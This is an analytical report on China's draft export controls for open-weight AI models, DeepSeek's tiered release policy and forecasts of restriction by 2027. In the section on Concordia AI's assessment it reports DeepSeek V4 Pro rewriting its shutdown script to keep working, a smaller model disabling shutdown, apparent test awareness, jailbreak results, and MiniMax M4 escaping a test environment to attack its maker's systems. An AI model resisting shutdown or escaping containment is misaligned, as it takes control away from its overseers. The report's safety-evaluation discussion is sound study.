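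The structure of the rules supports Chilukuri's concern. Before 16 October, a lab that had trained China's largest model could publish it without telling the trade authorities. Under the revised catalogue, it could not lawfully do so until an official issued a licence. Labs would then depend on the ministry to keep its promise of automatic licences. The ministry could narrow that promise, for example by reserving automatic licences for models below a second, higher threshold or by requiring a hacking test first. Neither change would need a new law, because the power to license restricted technology already exists.

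*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, takes a position between the two, arguing that Beijing is not cutting off open models but is making clear that it can. This is the most accurate description of the draft, though it slightly overstates what is new, because Beijing could already have stopped a release with a phone call. The draft would add a legal basis for doing so, a routine way for officials to learn of releases in advance, and a clear rule that publishing the weights of a listed model is an export.

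Better tests would make this power more useful and might also make officials more tempted to use it. In July CNAS warned in The Wire China that, without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, some judgements about which models are safe to release may be wrong, and that a model wrongly judged safe would spread worldwide. An automatic licence avoids such errors only because officials do not judge the model at all. If they gained confidence in their tests, or if an open Chinese model caused serious harm, they would have a reason to start judging models, and the licensing system would already be in place.

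## Developers' own limits on releasing weights

MOFCOM's planned automatic licence would let officials record an open release without judging how dangerous the model is. In the second half of 2026, several Chinese developers began to make that judgement themselves. DeepSeek published the most detailed rules on 3 December. If one of its models matches the world's best in a dangerous field, the company will keep the weights private unless its own analysis shows that the remaining risk is safely below a "red line". Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax have each held something back too, but less detail is available. There is no direct evidence that officials ordered any of these limits.

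### DeepSeek's two approvals and three levels

DeepSeek's document is a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk". 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that the company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, arguing among other things that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model and keep users' data under local control.

The company will approve hosted access and open release separately. A model that is safe enough for DeepSeek's website and API therefore doesn't automatically qualify for download, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. In both cases DeepSeek assesses four domains:

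- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological risks;
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale;
- loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves.

In each domain, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. They also give the model a level by comparing it with other companies' models:

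| Level | The model's ability in the domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards and the ethics committee's approval; DeepSeek must also consider releasing in stages |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

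"Frontier" here means the leading closed models available through an API. A red line is the level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk left after safeguards. For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that keep working after release, which favours careful selection of training data over server filters.

DeepSeek also requires candidates for open release to be tested without the external filters, or guardrails, that protect its hosted service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). These tests match what people who download the weights will get, but the refusals trained into the weights still operate, so a tougher test would remove those too to cover the worst case.

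DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that outside experts may join when necessary. DeepSeek also requires its safety evaluation teams to be independent of the teams that manage releases. The committee is less independent, since it includes people who build and sell the models and has no guaranteed seat for an outsider.

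If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company will not go ahead with the release. According to 凤凰网, it could instead pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capabilities.

Each general-purpose model will come with a public model card that confirms the assessment, summarises the results and gives the reasons for release. However, DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish the full safety-margin analysis for its strongest models. Because it also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, two careful readers of a model card could disagree about whether an L3 model should have been released.

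The listed safeguard of licences and acceptable-use terms looks weak. 程 reports that these will cover the harms in the policy, but DeepSeek mostly uses the permissive MIT licence, so it would need a stricter licence or separate terms.

### A model that is dangerous in one domain

Suppose DeepSeek trains a compact model that specialises in programming. The scores below are invented, on a scale where 100 is the most dangerous ability:

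| Domain | Best open model | Best closed model | DeepSeek's candidate | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 55 | 75 | 78 | **L3** |
| Chemical and biological risks | 60 | 80 | 41 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 65 | 38 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 60 | 30 | L1 |

The candidate averages about 47 across the four domains, compared with 52.5 for the best open models, so it would be unremarkable under a rule based on overall scores. Under DeepSeek's rule, the L3 result for cyberattacks determines how the company must handle the whole release, because the weights are a single file and the company can't release the model's capabilities in the three harmless domains without those in the fourth.

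DeepSeek would then proceed roughly as follows:

1. Evaluators test the model with the external filters off.
2. They estimate the cyber risk. They record how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain they are and why, how much the model adds to what attackers can already do, and how much it contributes to the cumulative risk.
3. They compare the remaining risk with the red line. If the line were, say, a complete attack on a well-defended company without human help, a model that still needed an expert at several steps might leave a margin. A model that finished the attack in most attempts would not.
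4. If there is a margin, they document it and ask the committee for approval. With approval, DeepSeek can publish the weights.
5. If there isn't, the weights stay private. DeepSeek could still offer the model through its API if the hosted version passed its own assessment.

The company could also try to remove the hacking skill and start again. That would weaken this model's programming, since the two skills overlap so much.

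China's draft export list could treat the same model differently. With 300 billion parameters and a mediocre overall ranking, the model would probably fall outside the three tests for large models, though officials might still apply one of the cybersecurity entries.

### The framework behind the red lines

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, wrote this voluntary framework. It is separate from TC260's similarly named AI Safety Governance Framework and from the open-weights guidance that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai.

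The method in version 1.0 starts by dividing a risk into three parts: the environment in which someone deploys a model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. For example, a model that can write attack code poses a different risk on a monitored server than on a criminal group's own computers. This reasoning supports DeepSeek's decision to assess hosted access and open release separately.

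In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai laboratory applied version 1.0 of the framework to seven areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, strategic deception and AI research that runs without human control. It tested models against two kinds of threshold. Crossing a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and crossing a red line calls for suspending development or deployment. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion.

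Those results are now old. In August 2026 Concordia AI announced that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

DeepSeek's levels depend on what competitors have published, and DeepSeek uses them to decide how closely to examine a model. It then uses the framework's lines, which don't depend on competitors, to decide whether an L2 or L3 model is too dangerous to publish.

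### Concordia AI's shutdown test

About a week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI released the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside test of DeepSeek's flagship open model. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, but the two agreed on the fee in advance, regardless of the outcome, and DeepSeek did not review, change or veto the findings. Concordia AI isn't a complete outsider, since it helped write the framework DeepSeek uses, but the assessment's most quoted result is unflattering to DeepSeek.

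The testers used V4 Pro through an API, without access to its internal workings. They ran it with and without guardrails and compared it with its April predecessor and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026), for the shutdown test they placed the model in a working environment containing a script that would switch it off once it had finished a task, then checked whether it tampered with the script.

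V4 Pro rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. In one run it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working. The public summary doesn't give the number of cases or the exact prompts, so it is hard to judge how precise the percentages are.

It is also unclear how well the test predicts ordinary behaviour. In 80% of the unguarded runs, the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. It might have treated the script as part of a puzzle, or behaved better than it would have unobserved. Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the result.

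A separate test of a smaller model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, suggests that instructions matter a great deal. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) reports that when the Beijing group Fangcun AI only warned the model that it would be stopped, it disabled its shutdown script in 39% of runs. When the testers told it to allow the shutdown, it did so in less than 3%. A model that resists mainly because nobody has told it not to is easier to manage than one that ignores a direct order. But the two tests used different models, so the Fangcun result doesn't show how V4 Pro would respond to the same instruction.

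The jailbreak results are more relevant to open release. When attackers adapted their prompts to the model's refusals, V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain. Guardrails, which don't come with the weights, recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in every area. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help with tasks such as fixing failed laboratory experiments.

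Under DeepSeek's new policy, the model would therefore probably be L1 in all four domains. The company could publish it after an ordinary assessment, with no red-line analysis, despite the 40% result. The levels compare abilities, and a model can be weaker than its rivals but more inclined to misbehave. Concordia AI likewise warns that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk". DeepSeek also plans to test what models tend to do, so the ordinary assessment might still catch the problem if it is strict enough.

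DeepSeek launched V4 Pro 0813 on 13 August, and Concordia AI published the findings of its outside test more than three months later, too late to affect the release.

### What Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax held back

Other developers have limited particular models without publishing such detailed conditions.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to the heading of a September brief by Concordia AI. In a staged release, a company usually gives selected testers or users of its hosted service access first and publishes the weights later. It is unclear which parts Z.ai held back or for how long, but any delay in releasing the weights had ended by November, when Concordia AI counted GLM-5.3 among the open-weight models in its DeepSeek assessment.

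**Moonshot** curbed Kimi's offensive cyber abilities, according to the heading of Concordia AI's 29 October brief. Kimi K3's weights had been public for three months by then, so a new limit could affect only Moonshot's hosted service or its next model. The limit has no known end date.

MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of M4, which has 2.7 trillion parameters, and plans to offer those capabilities separately to a limited group of "compliant domestic research institutions". *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that, during training and evaluation, M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks, found serious unknown flaws in widely used open-source code, and combined flaws to escape a test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. The company strengthened its internal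 defences as a result.

Ma gives no date for the end of MiniMax's restriction, and the unrestricted version of M4 remains private. She compares M4 with other open-weight models, which suggests that the public version is or will be open, but she doesn't say whether the company has posted its weights.

| Developer | What it held back | How long | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Future L3 models without a safety margin | Until an analysis shows a margin | V4 Pro public since before the policy |
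| Z.ai | Part of the GLM-5.3 release; details unclear | No later than November 2026 | Published |
| Moonshot | Offensive cyber abilities of Kimi | No known end date | K3 public since 27 July, before the limit |
| MiniMax | Some capabilities of M4 | No known end date | Unrestricted version private; status of the public version unclear |

MiniMax's approach is the most interesting for open release because it might let a company publish a strong general model while keeping its most dangerous skills private. Whether this works depends on how MiniMax made the public version. If it only trained M4 to refuse hacking requests, users with the weights could undo the refusals. If it left out the training that produced the skills, attackers would have to do that training themselves. Even then, a model that is very good at programming probably has most of what it needs to learn hacking quickly.

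Ma adds that Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly announced restrictions against misuse. These may apply only to hosted services, in which case they would not affect open release.

### A threshold that rivals can raise

The thresholds for DeepSeek's levels rise whenever another company releases the weights of a better model. In the invented example, the best open model scored 55 for cyberattacks. A DeepSeek model that scored 60 would be L2 and would need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If a competitor then published the weights of a model that scored 62, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1, and DeepSeek could publish it after an ordinary assessment even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

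The L3 threshold moves in the same way. A model scoring 78 would be L3 while the best closed model scored 75, but would fall to L2 once an American company offered one scoring 85. The draft export list's top-ten test has a similar flaw, though DeepSeek at least compares models separately in each dangerous domain.

One reasonable argument for a relative threshold is that a criminal who can already download a better hacking model gains little from a weaker one, so DeepSeek would lose users by withholding its model without making anyone much safer. The threshold also rises as the field advances, and the company doesn't have to agree with anyone on a number for "too dangerous".

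A model can add to the danger without being the strongest, which weakens the argument. It may be small enough to run on cheap hardware, have weaker refusals or be easier to fine-tune. Many slightly weaker models also give attackers more choice, and together they could be more useful than the strongest model alone. DeepSeek's evaluators are supposed to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk, which could catch some of these cases if they treat it as important enough.

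A bigger problem is that the least cautious developer sets the standard for everyone else. If all labs published only L1 models, the line would stay where it was because the best open model would never improve. The line rises when a lab publishes an L2 or L3 model, or when a lab with no such policy releases a stronger model. For instance, if MiniMax released the unrestricted M4 weights, DeepSeek could probably publish a much better hacking model without a red-line analysis. DeepSeek's rules are therefore stricter while MiniMax withholds those weights, and DeepSeek cannot control how long it does so.

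Özcan and colleagues argue that openness should depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, not on precedent. DeepSeek's L1 rule relies heavily on precedent, since it treats a model more lightly if someone else has already released a stronger one. DeepSeek could correct much of this by requiring a red-line analysis for any model that completes a specified simulated attack or gives a specified level of help with a pathogen, however strong its competitors are.

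The strictest level may also rarely apply. Chinese open models still trail the best American ones in most dangerous domains, and V4 Pro trailed even the best open models. DeepSeek will need to decide whether to count US models that only approved organisations can use, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Counting them would raise the L3 threshold, making the policy less strict, and DeepSeek would have to rely on other people's tests.

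### Whether officials asked for these limits

No official, company or leak has tied any of the four developers' limits to a government instruction. Liu Wei, a researcher at a Beijing university, told Ma that the tighter rules were "self-initiated". That is the most explicit statement so far, but it is weak evidence, because an academic speaking to a state newspaper would probably say the same even if officials had privately pressured the companies.

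The companies know what worries the government. Z.ai attended MOFCOM's talks on overseas access a few months before it released GLM-5.3 in stages, and state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered exports in October. But companies of this size routinely deal with officials. Officials also allowed the release of V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, as Webster notes, although they could have stopped it.

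MiniMax's decision to reserve some of M4's abilities for domestic institutions looks most like state policy. It matches the government's wish to keep valuable know-how in China, and a company concerned only with safety might also have invited trusted foreign researchers. However, MiniMax could have made this choice without any government instruction, because domestic institutions are easier to supply. M4 is above the draft export list's size threshold, so giving the full weights to a foreign institute would probably require registration now and an ordinary licence later.

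A state rule may also explain why DeepSeek has an ethics committee and how large it is. China's 2023 trial measures on ethics review in science and technology, which MOST issued with other bodies, require such committees to have at least seven members. The rule doesn't specify when DeepSeek should withhold weights.

Foreign influences are at least as visible. DeepSeek's four domains closely match those in the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also uses the term "systemic risk", so the company may have written the policy partly with European regulators and customers in mind. 程 points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced plans to slow down for safety reasons in the same week. The motive may also be partly commercial, since a company earns more from a frontier model that customers can use only through its API.

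Chinese companies used to say less about such risks because of official attitudes. In 2025 DIGITIMES cited a report that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks but had not published it. It also cited experts who thought that official vigilance encouraged this discretion. DeepSeek now publishes its release conditions and has paid for an outside test that produced embarrassing results. It must at least believe that Beijing will tolerate this openness, and it may have asked Beijing first.

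DeepSeek set this policy itself and can change it. In its Chinese report, Yicai doubts whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The first real test will come when DeepSeek has an L3 model that its customers want to download and a rival is about to publish a similar one.

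## Forecasts and arguments about restriction by the end of 2027

The outlook for open weights depends only partly on what the state requires, because DeepSeek can change its release policy at any time. By the end of 2027, developers of the largest Chinese models will probably need an export licence before they publish the weights, and they will probably get one. A publicly known refusal is much less likely, and a general ban is improbable. These judgements rest on little evidence. Metaculus, Manifold and RAND's forecasting site appear to have no questions on whether China will restrict open release by a set date, and most analysts give no probabilities with their predictions.

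### Predictions from analysts

Most of the dated predictions followed Reuters' report of 7 July 2026 on MOFCOM's talks with AI companies. The next day, Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, as saying that China might reach the same conclusion about Mythos-level models as the United States had. In *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, published at about the same time, Gradient Flow advised software developers to keep a backup supplier but did not expect Chinese open models to disappear.

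| Source | Date (2026) | Prediction | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witzke, in Shen | 8 July | China may find Mythos-level models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form" | Undecided; Kimi K3 came out 19 days later but was well below Mythos at hacking |
| Gradient Flow | About July | Some new models will not appear worldwide at once with weights; labs' next releases will give the first real sign | Largely right |
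| The Strategist | July | "a combination of opening up and closing off" | Right, but almost any outcome would fit |
| The Wire China | 26 July | Openness and security will become harder to reconcile | Too vague to score |
| Cheung and Wang | 13 August | Beijing will probably handle the remaining risk with tiers | Partly right; MOFCOM drafted thresholds but promised automatic licences |
| Webster | 17 August | Officials will curb releases only when risks they can't reduce outweigh the benefits | No known curb |
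| The Straits Times | 23 October | Beijing is not cutting off open models now but is showing that it can | Right so far |
| Concordia AI | 29 October | The export controls are "not the end of open weight" | Right so far |

None of these predictions has a deadline. Gradient Flow's is the best supported because it could easily have proved wrong. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in September, a month before MOFCOM published its draft, so a lab changed its behaviour before the rules changed. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) described the weights as downloadable by 22 October, six days after the registration duty began. The duty therefore did not keep the model private for long, if it applied to the model at all.

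### ChinaTalk's odds for a Chinese Mythos

The only probabilities close to this question are in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, which appeared the day after Xi's July speech. Four of the newsletter's writers gave odds on what would happen once a Chinese lab matched Mythos. In the first scenario, the lab publishes the weights and officials hardly interfere. In the second, ministries and trusted companies get the model first, and the public later gets API access and a weakened open version. In the third, the state keeps the full model for itself.

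| Writer | Open release | Staged access | State keeps the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Jordan argued that open release brings China diffuse benefits, such as goodwill abroad, while the harm falls on a security state that doesn't want to hand out hacking tools. Aqib was more optimistic because K3 had come out without any fuss, though he also thought labs would seek informal approval before releasing anything alarming. Lily worried about the quality of the advice officials get, because everyone with the expertise to brief them also has a stake in the AI race. Irene pointed to China's history of secret strategic projects, including its nuclear weapons programme, and thought outsiders would never find out if her favoured scenario came true.

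The odds apply only if a Chinese lab reaches Mythos's level, and they have no end date, although Jordan mentions the next two years. The last two columns therefore can't be added to give a two-thirds chance of restriction by the end of 2027. The scenarios also don't separate government restriction from other outcomes. The first, "open" scenario ends with the government testing later models for hacking ability before it licenses them, which is itself a restriction. In the second, the lab's own management, rather than the government, decides to sell API access and keep the best weights.

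MiniMax's M4 is the closest thing to a test so far. Reserving the model's strongest capabilities for vetted domestic institutions looks much like ChinaTalk's second scenario, except that no official is known to have been involved. Whether the forecast was correct depends on whether it was about who gets access to the model or who makes that decision.

Other forecasts concern when more capable models will arrive. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie said in June that China would match Mythos before the end of the year. In April the forecasting group Sentinel gave 15 December 2026 as the average expected date for an open model with Mythos-level capabilities, with a range from May 2026 to May 2028. It later gave a 73% chance of a Chinese model at the level of Anthropic's Fable by March 2027. If these forecasts are roughly right, Beijing will have to decide well before the end of 2027 whether to allow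 the open release of such a model.

### Near misses on the forecasting sites

The closest question by subject is Manifold's *Will any country officially ban or heavily restrict*. In May 2026, about ten traders on the play-money betting site put a 32% chance on a country restricting the use of advanced AI systems in this way before 1 January 2027. Even a final Chinese catalogue would probably not resolve the question as a yes, because it is about using and deploying AI, and licensing counts only if severe limits prevent widespread commercial use.

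The closest forecast by date is *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), a Metaculus question from October 2023 that was asked for several years in turn. It resolved no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the 2026 version. The version for 1 January 2028 would give some evidence about China, since Chinese labs publish most of the best open models. However, a strong American open model could produce a yes even if Beijing banned all open releases, and a no might only mean that companies had closed their models to make money.

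The Metaculus question *Before 2028, will powerful open-source AI be regulated more tightly* is about new US law. In 2024, ten forecasters put the probability at 25%, which is weak evidence of whether China will restrict open releases.

Another small market uses the same compute threshold as the draft export list, 10^26 FLOP. Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China* stood at 73% in May 2026, with 13 traders and a deadline at the end of the year. K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were probably trained with less compute than that, so the traders may have been too confident, unless a lab has done such a run without publishing the details.

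### Four definitions, four answers

The same facts give different answers depending on what "restrict" means.

| Definition | End of 2026 | What would make it true at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must register some open releases | Yes, since 16 October, on the most likely reading of Announcement No. 48 | The duty continues, or a licence requirement replaces it |
| Developers need a licence above a threshold | No, unless MOFCOM finishes the catalogue within weeks | The final catalogue takes effect and keeps a threshold for large models |
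| Officials refuse a release at their discretion | No known case | Evidence emerges that officials refused, delayed or set conditions on a release |
| The state bans open release above a threshold | No | A law, regulation or "prohibited" catalogue entry covers frontier models in general |

If Moonshot published a 3-trillion-parameter successor to K3 in September 2027, one day after receiving an automatic licence, China would count as restricting open releases under the first two definitions but not the last two. Newspapers could correctly report both that China now licenses open models and that it still allows the release of its best ones.

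Small differences in wording can also change how a forecasting question resolves. A question on whether a *registration* duty is in force on 31 December 2027 could resolve as no if a stricter rule had replaced it. A question about a *capability* threshold might exclude the draft's limit of 2 trillion parameters, which measures size, but include its top-ten test.

The third definition is the hardest to apply. MOFCOM can already restrict a technology temporarily with the State Council's approval, so the government arguably had the power to stop a release before October. Whether it has used that power is harder to establish, because an order given by telephone leaves no evidence. A forecaster should therefore require evidence that outsiders can check, such as a company statement or reports from two reliable news organisations.

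A loosely worded question about a ban could also give a misleading result. If the final catalogue keeps the proposed ban on exporting models trained on core data, "Will China ban the export of any AI model?" would resolve as yes, even though DeepSeek and Moonshot could still release their models openly.

### When the catalogue could become final

MOFCOM and the science ministry have published two other draft revisions of the catalogue since 2022. Their timing gives a rough guide:

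| Draft published | Final version | Interval | Same interval from 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2022 | 21 December 2023 | 356 days | 7 October 2027 |
| 2 January 2025 | 15 July 2025 | 194 days | 28 April 2027 |

Both final versions took effect on publication, and both drafts had a comment period of about a month, as the 2026 draft did. The window is therefore late April to early October 2027, though two cases may not be enough to establish one.

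The second half of that window seems more likely. The quick revision of 2025 was small, with one new entry, on battery materials, while the slower one reworked dozens of entries. The current draft adds 40 technologies in three industries, and the ministries also have to design the automatic licence. They have less reason to hurry because they already learn about exports through the registration duty. On the other hand, the numerical limits for AI will quickly become outdated, and the drafters had already consulted companies for months before October.

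The ministries could still drop the large-model item from the draft, though it is central to the draft and they have explained it in public. In December 2022 they proposed seven new entries and adopted four.

The slower of the two earlier revisions took 356 days, and the end of 2027 is 441 days after the draft appeared. The author estimates an 85% chance that the final catalogue will be in effect by the end of 2027. Most of the remaining 15% is the chance of a deliberate delay, for example as part of a trade deal with Washington.

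### The case for tighter control

The argument from danger needs three premises:

1. Chinese open models keep getting better at tasks such as hacking and biological work.
2. At some point officials will decide that the danger to China outweighs the benefits of openness.
3. They will then stop releases, and not settle for a milder measure.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor tests leading models for dangerous abilities and for safe behaviour, then combines the two into a Risk Index. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which covers the year to the third quarter of 2025, reports that the highest index of any model rose 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models were far more capable than others but about equally safe. Open-weight models were roughly as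 capable and as safe as proprietary ones.

The severalfold rise that Concordia AI announced in August 2026 was much larger. But the organisation had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, so some of the rise may come from changes in the tests, and it would be unwise to treat the two sets of figures as a single trend. Progress is also uneven. A May 2026 update found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The stagnation is more worrying for open models, since users can remove many of the safeguards that improved.

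Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) repeats a British estimate that open models lag the frontier by four to seven months. Applied mechanically, that estimate would put an open equivalent of Mythos between August and November 2026. Neither K3 nor DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched Mythos. Mythos may have been an unusually large jump, or the lag may be longer for the hardest tasks.

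The second premise is harder to assess because nobody outside the government knows where the line is. Webster accepts that there should be a line, but doesn't base it on a model's ability alone. ChinaTalk's Aqib adds that state-owned companies have notoriously poor cybersecurity and might be the first victims. An embarrassing attack on one of them could move the line quickly. Webster also raises the risk to China's reputation, since foreign governments would blame China for a disaster caused by a Chinese model, as many did over Covid.

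The third premise is the weakest. If officials became alarmed about biological risks, they could require labs to filter their training data or limit hosted services, and Webster thinks they might well consider that enough. Filtering is less promising against hacking because the skill overlaps with ordinary programming. If Beijing does stop the open release of a model, it will therefore most likely be one that is good at hacking.

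Another argument is that the state will eventually stop labs from publishing weights, because publishing gives competitors valuable technology that the state wants to keep at home to protect China's lead. But China mostly doesn't have a lead yet, so it gives away less by publishing. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of US computing power and was two years behind. Tang Jie said in January that the gap between the two countries' models may not have narrowed at all.

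The argument for restriction would be stronger if Chinese labs took first place. K3 already did so in front-end coding and nobody stopped its release, but a lead in one kind of programming gives China little to protect. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) gives the official explanation that the revision is routine management not directed at any country. That suggests there is no plan to protect a lead, but ministries tend to describe export controls this way whatever their purpose.

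Another reason to expect restriction is that automatic licences are easy to withdraw once the catalogue is final. But China would still need a motive to withdraw them, so this matters mainly in combination with the argument from danger.

### The case for continued openness

The most familiar argument against restricting open release is that it encourages foreign adoption. Just Security reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year and that more than 200,000 models are derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare argues that countries are really competing to supply the models everyone else builds on, a position that becomes more valuable the longer a country holds it. A speaker on the Trivium China Podcast says China has hoped for 15 years to have a technology stack that is widely adopted abroad.

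Selling API access instead would not always preserve that position. A product director at Z.ai, quoted by Cheung and Wang, says a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". Customers who distrust a Chinese server may still run Chinese weights on their own servers.

However, nearly all downloads are of small models, which restrictions with a frontier threshold would not affect. US policy may also make foreign adoption less valuable to Beijing. Lawfare notes that a US defence bill required DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days, and that some Americans now see Chinese models as they saw Huawei equipment. By July, Washington was debating whether to ban open models by country of origin. If the American market closed, Beijing would have one less reason to avoid restrictions, though it would still have to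 consider adoption in other countries.

Chinese labs also need to release their models openly because they are short of chips. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers that Moonshot couldn't. If the government had forced Moonshot to keep K3 closed, the company would not have had enough computing capacity to meet demand.

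The shortage affects the whole industry. In 2025 the four biggest US technology firms put $350 billion or more into AI, and the comparable Chinese firms put in under $40 billion. Luong leaves open whether China's open approach is a preference or an adaptation to necessity. If it is an adaptation, it should last about as long as the shortage. Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their products to a published model. They need the help because, according to Liang, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

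Alvin Wang Graylin considers the situation less pressing, calling the scarcity of computing power "a managed condition rather than a crisis" in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Labs have reorganised around it, though one burden is the time their engineers spend adapting models to domestic chips. ChinaTalk's Jordan instead argues that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai will eventually need to charge for their best work, because they don't own a chip or cloud business that profits when models are cheap. He may be right, but companies would then be closing their models themselves, which would give the state less reason to intervene.

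Some observers think Beijing wants open models to hurt American companies. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists among its explanations a drive to undermine the revenue of the US labs, which depend on selling access. In July, Jordan saw no coordinated national strategy of this kind, though he thought one might be emerging. Such a strategy would be a strong reason to keep releasing open models, particularly frontier ones, because small models don't threaten OpenAI's or Anthropic's prices.

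Diplomacy with developing countries gives Beijing more reason to keep smaller models open than frontier ones. Twenty-nine countries joined the World AI Cooperation Organization as founding members in July. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing set up a decade earlier, but with access to models in place of development finance. They also quote Zhang Huibin, a law professor who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too, an approach he calls "using technology to carry rules". But a ministry in a poor country is unlikely to run a 1.56-terabyte model and can use a smaller one, so Beijing could end open release of the largest models without breaking many promises to its partners.

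Webster instead argues that asking why China hasn't cracked down assumes that it should have, and he sees little basis for that assumption. He compares the question to the decades American political scientists spent asking when China would democratise, which one of his professors likened to waiting for Godot. He recommends studying how Chinese officials actually weigh the risks.

Webster wrote this two months before the draft export list, which shows that MOFCOM did want formal control over open releases. The draft still fits his account fairly well, since the ministry asked for records and let releases continue. He also accepts that a major incident could lead officials to stop the most advanced releases, even if they allowed the others.

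### What the US rule on remote chip access changes

Chinese labs have been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes this harder. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, a November note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

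The rule is too new to have visibly affected releases, but it could affect them in more than one way. Slower training would mean fewer Chinese models near the frontier by the end of 2027, so officials would have fewer occasions to object to one. It would also make a 10^26 FLOP training run less likely, so the draft's compute test would matter even less than it does now. A lab with fewer machines to serve its own customers also has more reason to publish its models' weights and let others host them.

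On the other hand, frontier models would become scarcer and more expensive to make, which strengthens the argument for keeping them in China. MOFCOM might also hold up licences in retaliation. On balance, the rule probably makes a refusal before 2028 slightly less likely, mostly by delaying the models that would provoke one.

The rule also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If Moonshot publishes no large model in the first half of 2027, some observers will suspect an official order when the real cause is a shortage of chips.

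### Signs to watch

The probabilities below are the author's estimates for 31 December 2027. The outcomes are not mutually exclusive, since a country can require licences and refuse to grant some of them.

| Outcome | Author's own estimate | Observable signs |
|---|---|---|
| A registration or licence duty applies to some open releases | 95% | More companies report registering; MOFCOM names open release explicitly in a notice |
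| A licence requirement above a threshold is in effect | 75% | A final catalogue that keeps item 266504X; published steps for the automatic licence |
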